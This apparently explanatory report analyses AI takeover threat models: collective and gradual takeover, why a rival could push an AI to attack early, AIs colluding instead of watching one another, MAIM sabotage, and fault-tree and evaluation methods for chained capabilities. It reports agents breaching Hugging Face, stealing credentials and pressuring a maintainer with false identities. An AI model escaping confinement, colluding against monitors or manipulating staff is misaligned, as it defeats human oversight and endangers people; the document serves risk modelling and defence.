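Sotala considers it fairly unlikely that one group could stay far ahead for more than a few years, because the competition is so strong. He allows for exceptions, such as a secret breakthrough or a monopoly on some scarce resource. If the first AGI needs a huge amount of hardware, a few rich organisations might be the only ones to have AGI until better software reduces the requirement. If it needs little hardware and the algorithms are public, many groups could build one. A developer that cautiously keeps its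 AI confined also gives less careful projects time to catch up.

A company might be able to control a state without outgrowing it. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with him about takeoff, found it plausible that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replies that he imagines a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology, rather than fighting it. Usually, he imagines this happening after the corporation's own AIs have taken over the corporation. Manipulation would then turn a lead in AI into control of the state's army.

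### Collective takeoff

Many AIs might also outgrow humanity together, without any one of them dominating the rest. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) calls this a collective takeoff and bases it on the work of Magnus Vinding and J. Storrs Hall. Vinding argues that much of what people call human intelligence belongs to society rather than to individuals. Thirty humans without inherited knowledge and tools would not rule the Earth any more than thirty chimpanzees do, and nobody can make a pencil alone. On this view, an AI as clever as one person would be far less capable than humanity as a whole, and its easiest way to become more capable would be to trade with people.

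Trade stays worthwhile even for an AI that improves itself because, as Hall notes, the rest of the economy improves too. But its best trading partners may soon be other AIs. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, a job that feels like an hour's wait when it hires another such AI would feel like a month and a half's wait when it hires a person.

Trade lets AIs with different strengths remove one another's bottlenecks. In the invented plan that needs both an insider and control of a protected network, an AI that is good at recruitment but poor at hacking has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, as does an AI with the opposite strengths. Together they would have a 20 per cent chance. If each values the prize in proportion to its share, each gains by joining if it gets more than an eighth of the prize. Each also has to trust the other not to betray it or keep the whole prize, and such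 trust may be hard to establish between AIs with different aims.

In Hall's scenario, an AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in ten years. It doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold per year, which is the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues estimate the world's stock of AI chips is now growing. The match is a coincidence, because a chip is not equivalent to a fixed number of humans, but it suggests that Hall's rate is not absurd. Sustaining that rate for a decade would be hard, because each doubling would require enough new factories and power stations.

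Hall thought that people could not oversee such a community in real time. Ideas would spread through it so fast that a "cultural revolution" could overtake the whole network in minutes. A community that had traded peacefully for years might change its behaviour before anyone could respond.

The AIs' dependence on people would slow all this down. Thinking faster does not make a factory run faster, so AIs might as well order manufactured goods from humans. Vinding also stresses unwritten, tacit knowledge, such as which knobs to turn on an oil rig. Sotala finds this argument weaker than it once was, because tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI is good at. Businesses also reorganise themselves to give AI the data it needs. After DeepMind's AI improved the power efficiency of Google's already highly optimised data centres by 15 per cent, DeepMind considered asking for more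 sensors.

One reader of Sotala's post thought that manufacturing and transport would rule out a takeoff in minutes or days and might stretch it over decades. Another, Vadim Kosoy, warned that an AI might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative, and that trading with humans would not guarantee them much time to react. These points are compatible, because a slow takeoff leaves time to act only if people recognise the danger while the AIs still need them.

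### Four ways it could go

Sotala combines the level of advantage, the source of an AI's abilities and the number of AIs into four example scenarios.

| Scenario | Advantage | Ability at which AI turns hostile | Source of ability or power | How AI becomes free to act | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | Decisive | High | Intelligence explosion | It escapes | One |
| The gradual takeover | Major | High | Gradual shift of power to AI | People release it for economic reasons | Many |
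| The wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Low | Crucial capabilities | They escape | Many |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | Decisive | High | Crucial capabilities | It stays confined but is effectively in control | One |

A gradual takeover, unlike the classic one, requires no attack. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AIs and let them make more decisions with each upgrade. People know that this is risky, but by then they depend on the AIs too much to reverse it.

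Competition can push companies along this path even if their managers would prefer to go slowly. Sotala expects established firms to be wary, since a faulty system can be expensive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software error. A start-up has less to lose and more reason to take the risk. If its AI-run business does well, the older firms come under pressure to copy it. Employees may remain formally in charge throughout, but Zvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who cannot exercise their control in practice have lost it.

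### Why a rival could make an AI attack early

Most of the AIs in the wars of the desperate AIs attack with little hope of success, but doing so can be rational. By Shulman's condition for hostile action, an AI attacks when it expects more from the attempt than from cooperation. If success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 30, the AI attacks only if P, its own estimate of its chance of success, is above 0.3.

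If a rival AI has a two-in-three chance of taking control first and leaving this one with nothing, the value of cooperating with humans falls from 30 to 10, because this AI benefits from cooperation only if the rival doesn't take control. A P above 0.1 is now enough, even though the AI is no more capable or hostile to people than before.

A rival also makes it risky to wait. Sotala points out that an AI with competitors will try to act when its overall chance of success is best, which may be long before it is ready. Suppose the AI has a 15 per cent chance of success today and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, but the rival would act during that year. Attacking today could then be the better choice, because a successful attack would stop the rival.

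| Choice | Value with no rival | Value with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 10 |
| Attack today | 15 | 15 |
| Attack in a year | 40 | 13 |

The AI prepares for a year if it has no rival, but if it has one, it attacks immediately and fails 85 per cent of the time. An AI might also attack without hoping to rule anything, just to gain enough independence to resist a stronger AI later.

Many weak attempts can together be as dangerous as one strong one. If ten AIs each made an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 per cent.

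The condition applies to an AI with stable goals that weighs its options over the long term. No AI is known to have attacked because it feared a rival, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to understand how a test was scored. The model is better evidence about incentives than about what current systems would do. An AI that did reason this way could also misjudge its rivals, and a false report that another project was close to success would affect its decision as much as a true one.

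*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggests making cooperation more attractive. Developers could build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and could make credible promises that narrow the gap between an AI's gains from cooperating and from a successful attack. If cooperation were worth 90 in the example, the AI would need a P above 0.9 to prefer attacking when there is no rival, and above 0.3 when there is one. A rival therefore weakens the promise without making it useless. Such promises are hard to make credible, because a company that expects a competitor to overtake it cannot guarantee that it will still be able to keep them.

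### Whether AIs could check one another

Several AIs might instead keep one another in check. Software has detected intrusions into computer networks for decades, and Sotala cites proposals to use more advanced AIs with human-compatible values to defend people against AIs that lack such values. A reader of his 2017 post imagined a network of specialised systems acting as an AI police. These systems would already have made the easy improvements in AI design, so a newcomer could not gain a lead by making them first.

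Fear of one another might stop any single AI from dominating, but it would not be enough to protect people. Two AIs that cared nothing for humans could divide the world or fight over it. Sotala expects that people would be caught in the crossfire if there were many AIs with little interest in human values. Checks between AIs would help humanity only if those that value human welfare, and are willing to act on it, hold a large enough share of the AIs' combined power. They would also have to report what they see, which none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack is known to have done.

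Even well-meaning AIs that guard against attacks can all miss the same one. If three AIs each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing an attack and their mistakes are independent, at least one will notice it 87.5 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the figure may be no better than 50 per cent. It helps if the guards share a concern for people but were built differently, which is difficult to arrange if every company trains its models in a similar way.

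AIs made by one developer, especially copies of the same system, are more likely to have the same goals. The blogger xuenay (2016) observes that such AIs might coordinate better than any human group, even if none is superintelligent. If they put the group's interests first, they may work together when they are meant to watch one another. More AIs can serve as guards, but, as Sotala notes, there are then also more systems to contain, and one failure may be enough for a catastrophe.

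### Preventive sabotage between states

States could try to stop one another's dangerous AI projects before they are finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals have reason to act because a state that builds superintelligence may dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it doesn't.

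Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states could escalate from espionage to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, missile strikes and, at the extreme, wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas MAIM is meant to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage, so a state has to decide whether to act before it knows what the rival's project will be able to do.

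Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think no state could protect such a project. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this position stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists.

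One serious objection to MAIM is that states may be unable to tell which projects to stop, because dangerous AI research can use the same kind of data centre as an ordinary chatbot. Suppose that 5 of 100 large projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence services flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will flag 14 projects on average, about two-thirds of them harmless. Inspections would reduce the errors, and the threat of sabotage might persuade states to accept them. But *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and states would need much of the same information for MAIM.

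The proposal's preference for covert sabotage also conflicts with its reliance on deterrence. Deterrence works only if each side knows that the other is able and willing to act. Yet the paper favours cyberattacks that leave few traces, and points out that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. A state that does not realise it has been attacked will not be deterred by the attack, and one whose training run fails by chance may blame a rival and retaliate.

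Sabotage usually delays a project rather than ending it. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month delay leaves the target a factor of 2.8 behind where it would have been, enough to cancel a half-year lead. The saboteur then has to succeed repeatedly against a target that has learned to keep copies of its models and spread its work over several sites. The threat of sabotage may also encourage secrecy, and a government that expects discovery has reason to rush through the last and most dangerous stage of development.

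States might also not carry out the threat. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre could lead to nuclear war, and leaders will run that risk only if they believe that a rival's superintelligence would be about as bad. The paper cites the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not, and China got the bomb. Leaders who expect AI to advance gradually might also decide not to strike.

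Better AI could also make the vulnerability one-sided. A country with the best hacking models might be able to protect its own project and damage everyone else's. MAIM would then preserve that country's lead instead of producing the stalemate that the theory expects from mutual exposure. Rivals would have to rely more on missiles, the option with the greatest risk of war.

Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, has since helped write "AI 2040", a policy roadmap he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. In it, the United States and China prevent a race by being extremely open about their AI research. Openness would make false alarms less likely and give each side less reason to strike first. It would also spread the leaders' methods, which might narrow the gaps between the leading countries but enable more groups to build a dangerous system.

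## What this means for threat models and evaluations

People who want to prevent danger from AI, whether from one system or many, need a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and against what obstacles. Companies and governments already test AI models for dangerous abilities, but a test score indicates little about risk until someone works out what the ability could lead to. If one capability can provide what another requires, that analysis has to include the links between them.

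### Fault trees

Engineers have faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, where several small failures may combine into a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through the events that could cause it. Events under an AND gate must all happen, while any one event under an OR gate is enough. If two independent events each have a 50 per cent chance, the event above them has a 25 per cent chance with an AND gate and a 75 per cent chance with an OR gate.

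Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world. In their model, a catastrophe requires all of the following:

1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
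5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further down, the tree also has OR gates. For instance, people could build the initial AI to a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Copying a brain involves an AND gate, because someone would have to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital description and run that description as a simulation.

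Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of them too uncertain. They also don't know whether certain safety measures would each be enough or would all have to work, so they label those gates "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each reading a probability. Suppose two measures each have a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of each other. The chance of catastrophe is 9 per cent if both must fail and 51 per cent if one failure is enough. An analyst who thinks the two readings equally likely would put the chance at 30 per cent. In this example, the uncertainty about the gate matters more than a moderate error in either measure's chance of failing.

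In his chapter, Sotala replaces the capability part of this tree with something more general. An AI might gain a decisive or major advantage through its own takeoff, a collective takeoff, a gradual transfer of power, or a few crucial capabilities. The lines in his diagram stand for OR gates. The diagram shows the links among the takeoff enablers, and those among the crucial capabilities, only by a frame around each group.

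Unlike a gate, the frame has no rule for calculating with it. Someone who put numbers on the diagram and followed only the OR gates would treat manipulation, hacking and biological design as separate ways to fail, and would leave out how these capabilities reinforce one another, which the frame is meant to show.

### What a shared need does to the total

Suppose an AI has three possible routes to a catastrophe. All of them need help from someone outside, which the AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting. With that help, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each route on its own therefore has a 5 per cent chance, and an analyst who treated the three as fully independent would calculate the total as

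1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent.

But the AI either gets help or doesn't, and without it all three routes fail together. The correct total is the chance of getting help times the chance that at least one route then works:

0.1 × (1 − 0.5³) = 8.75 per cent.

Assuming independence here overstates the danger by more than half. The next table shows what happens when a defender blocks routes or makes help harder to get, and when the AI becomes better at manipulation.

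| Change | Chance of getting help | Routes open | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3 | 8.75% |
| Defender blocks one route | 10% | 2 | 7.5% |
| Defender blocks two routes | 10% | 1 | 5% |
| Defender makes help half as likely | 5% | 3 | 4.4% |
| AI becomes better at manipulation | 50% | 3 | 43.75% |

Halving the AI's chance of getting help reduces the total risk more than completely closing two of the three routes. One improvement in manipulation multiplies the total risk by five, even though the AI has become no better at anything it does after getting help. If a threat model gave each route its own chance of finding help, an analyst could change one figure, forget the others, and miss both effects.

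### When abilities rise together

Assuming that success at each step is independent usually understates the danger of a plan with several steps. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, though this is "rarely justified". For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is also likely to be good at helping that software escape detection.

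Suppose a plan has four steps, and testers do not yet know how capable a new AI is. They think it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Its average chance at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6 per cent chance of completing the plan. But a strong AI would complete the plan 66 per cent of the time and a weak one almost never would, so the true figure is about 33 per cent. The testers would underestimate the risk by a factor of five even though their estimate for each step was correct.

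Correcting for this is laborious, because a risk model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues think this is a practical reason to keep risk models small, since estimates of how parameters are related may be so uncertain that adding them makes the result worse. In the example, though, one extra quantity, the AI's general ability, is enough to link all four steps. That simple correction would miss cases where one capability is far more advanced than the rest, which seems likely for hacking.

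### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

AI companies mostly look at one kind of capability at a time. According to Jackson and colleagues, the companies' published safety frameworks define capability levels that should trigger a response, such as pausing deployment or tightening security. Most of these definitions are qualitative. For instance, "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon describes a real concern but gives no figure a regulator could enforce.

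OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three "Tracked Categories" of frontier capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

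That definition already covers the many steps of a sophisticated attack, but only within one domain. Manipulation isn't a Tracked Category. When OpenAI updated the framework, it announced that "Persuasion risks will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework", through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Those measures suit mass propaganda. They are less suited to an AI that persuades one employee to open a door, since a model could become much better at such persuasion without coming any closer to a threshold in the framework.

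Even when two capabilities each have a threshold, the thresholds can also miss the danger of combining them. Suppose a company acts when a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at a dangerous task, and a plan needs two such tasks. An old model has a 10 per cent chance at each and a new one has 45 per cent. The new model is below the threshold on both tasks, but the chance of completing the plan has risen from 1 per cent to about 20 per cent.

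OpenAI also lists Research Categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. They include long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, deliberate underperformance in tests, and autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI that kept itself running and made copies would probably have to obtain computing power, pay for it and avoid being shut down, so a serious test of replication would come close to testing a combination of capabilities. OpenAI was still developing threat models and evaluations for these categories when it published the list.

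The safeguards required after a model crosses a threshold also differ by domain. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only category in the 2025 version that triggers safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. If so, high ability in biology would lead OpenAI to guard against malicious users but not against the model itself. This makes some sense while biology depends on people to do the laboratory work, but less sense for a model that can recruit them. According to the post, the framework also does not yet specify what OpenAI would do about Critical capabilities.

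Single-domain thresholds still have advantages because they are easy to understand and one test result can lead to action quickly. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on evaluations from the preceding few days. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. These restrictions would also hinder an AI that meant to use its hacking to support manipulation or theft. Because abilities tend to rise together, crossing a threshold in one domain may also give a rough warning about the others.

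Later that month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company did so because models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. OpenAI could use the rewrite to bring persuasion back into the framework, at least where it supports a cyberattack.

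Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR reviewed, also covers automated research in a separate section. Separating it keeps the argument manageable, but faster research affects the other risks mainly by improving every other capability.

Some laws define the risks to be assessed by the size of the harm instead. Jackson and colleagues describe California's Senate Bill 53 as requiring developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than Sotala's ten million deaths. It applies whichever capabilities cause the harm, so a developer could not dismiss a plausible chain just because its parts belong to different categories. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but it does not define them, and researchers have not agreed on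 what they are.

### Starting from a scenario

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* begins with a story in which an AI gains control through communication, social engineering and long-term planning. The website lists the dangerous capabilities the scenario requires and claims that such takeovers become possible once AIs have them. Because the scenario requires every capability on the list, like an AND gate in a fault tree, the least developed one is the most important to monitor.

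Listing the capabilities that would together make strategic advantage possible takes account of combinations, which separate thresholds for each domain don't. But an AI with every ability on the list might still fail because it lacks access to the right people or because defenders notice it. An AI might also succeed without one of the abilities if it could hire someone who had it. Such a list can therefore lead people to worry too early or too late, depending on what the author left out.

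*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pays more attention to who is acting. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate, which is higher when the outcome is harder to achieve, regardless of how bad it would be. It compares an actor's resources to a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, since a criminal group may have money and a state may have laboratories and trained staff. AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model may therefore give a well-equipped laboratory enough help to cause the harm, while a novice with the same help would still be far from able to.

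Two results show why evaluations need to cover the remaining steps in a threat model. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the AI group would have. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no clear difference to whether novices could complete all the core tasks. A company that tested only the written protocol might have mistaken success at that step for the ability to complete the whole process.

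The ladder image works less well for links between capabilities, because one rung can help supply another. Money that an AI earns or steals can pay for equipment it lacks, and an insider can give it access. The AI can therefore get closer to the gate than its own skill would take it. An evaluator who uses the image should ask what each new rung could help the AI obtain.

### Modelling whole pathways

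Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a complete pathway from capability to harm. Jackson and colleagues describe one method, by Wisakanto and others, that adapts the nuclear industry's approach for use with AI. Assessors consider an AI's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending emails or running code) and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forward from these features to a harm, then backward from a harm to what would make it possible. They also examine how the features interact and which could act as bottlenecks.

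Including affordances is sensible because recent incidents have depended on access as much as on skill. AISI's agents contacted real people partly because they had an internet connection, and OpenAI's agents could organise because they found a shared service that accepted messages. Without that access, the outcomes would have been quite different, even though the models' test scores would have been the same. Withdrawing a permission is also often easier than removing an ability.

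Murray and colleagues present a method for quantifying the risk of specific scenarios, which Jackson and colleagues also review. Analysts first use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how much AI changes each part of the scenario, guided by benchmark scores. A computer runs the calculation many times to show the range of uncertainty. A companion study of cyberattacks covers the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

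Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million, though none of the four increases looks alarming on its own. The companion study found that AI increased risk across attack types, more through new abilities in some and more through faster or easier attacks in others.

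Jackson and other colleagues have proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The network can include defences as well as attacks. It can also show directly that several routes depend on outside help, using one node for that help with an arrow to each route. But the network requires many estimates. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

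An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, meaning a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point. If hacking and manipulation improve each other, analysts have to draw each capability again for every period, so that hacking in the first week affects manipulation in the second. Over four weeks, two capabilities become eight nodes, each with its own probabilities. Jackson and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that it adds many uncertain figures. For most purposes it may be better to calculate the loop separately and use the result as a range for one capability.

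There is no record of AI catastrophes to check these models against. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. Even if two models give different damage estimates, both may identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, and that may be all a decision requires. Estimates of total risk need more caution, because a model that covers only a few scenarios gives something closer to a lower bound on that total, which is a poor basis for declaring an AI safe.

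### What a test of a chain would measure

To test a combination of two capabilities, testers must compare what an AI achieves with both against what it achieves with each alone. Suppose they ask an AI to obtain a protected file from a simulated company. In some runs it is allowed to write to the company's staff, in others it has hacking tools, and in the rest it has both or neither. The success rates in the table are invented.

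| | Without hacking tools | With hacking tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot write to staff** | 2% | 8% |
| **Can write to staff** | 6% | 30% |

Access to staff alone adds 4 percentage points and hacking tools alone add 6, but together they add 28. Testing each one separately would miss the extra 18 points.

Measuring the surplus takes many runs. With 10 runs in each of the four conditions, the margin of error would be about 37 points either way, so the result would mean little. With 100 runs in each, it would be about 12 points. Those 400 runs would cost about $67,000 at $168 each, the median cost for one model on AISI's hardened network. A government institute could afford this for one pair of capabilities, though it would also have to pay to build the company and its staff.

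As in the four-step plan, a surplus does not prove a link. To isolate one, testers could skip the persuasion in some runs and give the AI a password that an employee might have revealed. If the AI then gets much further into the network, the password matters. A separate experiment with consenting participants could measure how often the AI persuades someone to reveal such a password. Together, the two results give an estimate for the full chain without letting an AI attempt all of it.

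The score should also reflect more than whether the AI succeeds. CSIS recommends specifying the harmful outcome and the actor's existing resources, then measuring which bottleneck the AI weakens and how it changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. Testers should record what people still have to do and whether the same capability helps defenders. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. A test with no defenders would leave out that kind of help. It would also make an AI that obtained the file but set off every alarm look as dangerous as one that nobody noticed.

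### The case against testing chains

Testers can't test every combination of capabilities. Manipulation, cyberattack, biological design, AI research and earning money form 26 combinations of two or more. Repeating each test for a novice, an expert, an organisation and a state brings the total to 104, without varying the defences or the order of the steps. A new model may arrive before the testers have finished with the old one. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* already thought that both risk modelling and AI evaluation had too few resources to keep up.

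Safety is a more serious objection. A realistic chain needs access to email, money, tools and other people, which testers normally withhold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. CSIS argues that evaluators cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to after recent containment failures. In biology, no responsible tester would let an AI go as far as making a dangerous organism, so testers will always have to rely on judgement for the last steps. A detailed report of a successful chain could also help someone repeat it.

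These objections apply to testing every chain from beginning to end, but not to testing the few links on which the total risk depends, which a rough threat model can identify. In the example with three routes, raising one route's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent increases the total risk only from 8.75 to 9.75 per cent. Raising the chance of outside help by the same 40 points increases the total risk to 43.75 per cent. A tester with money for only one experiment should therefore test whether the AI can get outside help.

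Jackson and colleagues propose a similar use of sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each input to see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. This depends on the model's structure being roughly right, because a sensitivity analysis cannot show the importance of a link that is missing from the model.

### Barriers that cut several links

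Some barriers affect more than one route, like the need for outside help in the example. In biology, companies that make DNA to order may be such a barrier. An attacker might get a dangerous sequence from an AI, a stolen file or a paid expert, but would still have to turn it into physical material. A supplier that checks both the sequence and the customer can stop the order without knowing where the sequence came from.

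The two checks protect against different links. An AI that is good at deception might invent a convincing research institute and pass the customer check, but the sequence it ordered would still look dangerous. If the sequence resembles no known threat, the supplier has to rely on knowing who ordered it. According to CSIS, the American government's screening framework dates from 2023, and an update due in August 2025 is still unfinished. CSIS recommends extending the framework to cover public and private laboratories. Gaps in coverage matter a great deal because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

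Identity checks could weaken several other links. If opening an account, renting computers or receiving payments required proof of identity, an AI would find it harder to turn money into computing power or to pose as several people at once. The agent that pressured a software maintainer using invented identities would have found it harder to do so. However, the agents at OpenAI used real accounts whose credentials they had found or stolen, and checking identity when an account is opened doesn't prevent the account from being stolen later. Strict checks also reduce ordinary users' privacy, which is a reason to limit them to services that could be used to do serious harm.

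Securing the models protects against theft by rivals and misuse. An attacker who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or the monitoring that let Anthropic disrupt the 2025 espionage campaign. CSIS favours structured access for the strongest cyber models, which means giving them to approved users such as defenders before making them widely available. Structured access loses much of its effect once anyone can download an equally capable model.

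| Barrier | Links it weakens | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | From money, manipulation, stolen data or better AI to biological harm | A supplier that does not screen, or a false customer with an unfamiliar sequence |
| Identity checks | From money to computing power, and from false identities to trust | Stolen accounts, or people who act as go-betweens |
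| Secured weights and controlled access | From cyberattack to better AI, and from better AI to every other capability | An insider, or a similar model that anyone can download |
| Containment and monitoring of agents | From coordination to cyberattack, and from one intrusion to the next | A flaw in the isolation, or a response that comes too late |

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, but the same monitoring could catch an agent that was stealing passwords, deceiving a person or copying a model, so the company would not need a separate safeguard against each.

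A barrier is less effective if the AI has another way to get what the barrier blocks. Suppose the AI's 10 per cent chance of getting outside help comes from three independent methods (persuasion, payment and blackmail), each with about a 3.5 per cent chance of success. Blocking payment completely reduces the chance of help to 6.8 per cent and the total risk from 8.75 to 5.9 per cent. This still reduces the risk more than blocking one of the three routes would, but much less than if payment were the only method of getting help.

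In their diagrams, Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from a safety measure to each event it could affect, because the same measure may work well at one point and badly at another. In their example, a review board might strongly influence large, dedicated AI projects but have little influence on an AI that emerged from networks people already depended on. The same approach would suit DNA screening or identity checks, with a separate estimate of each measure's effect on every link it is supposed to cut.
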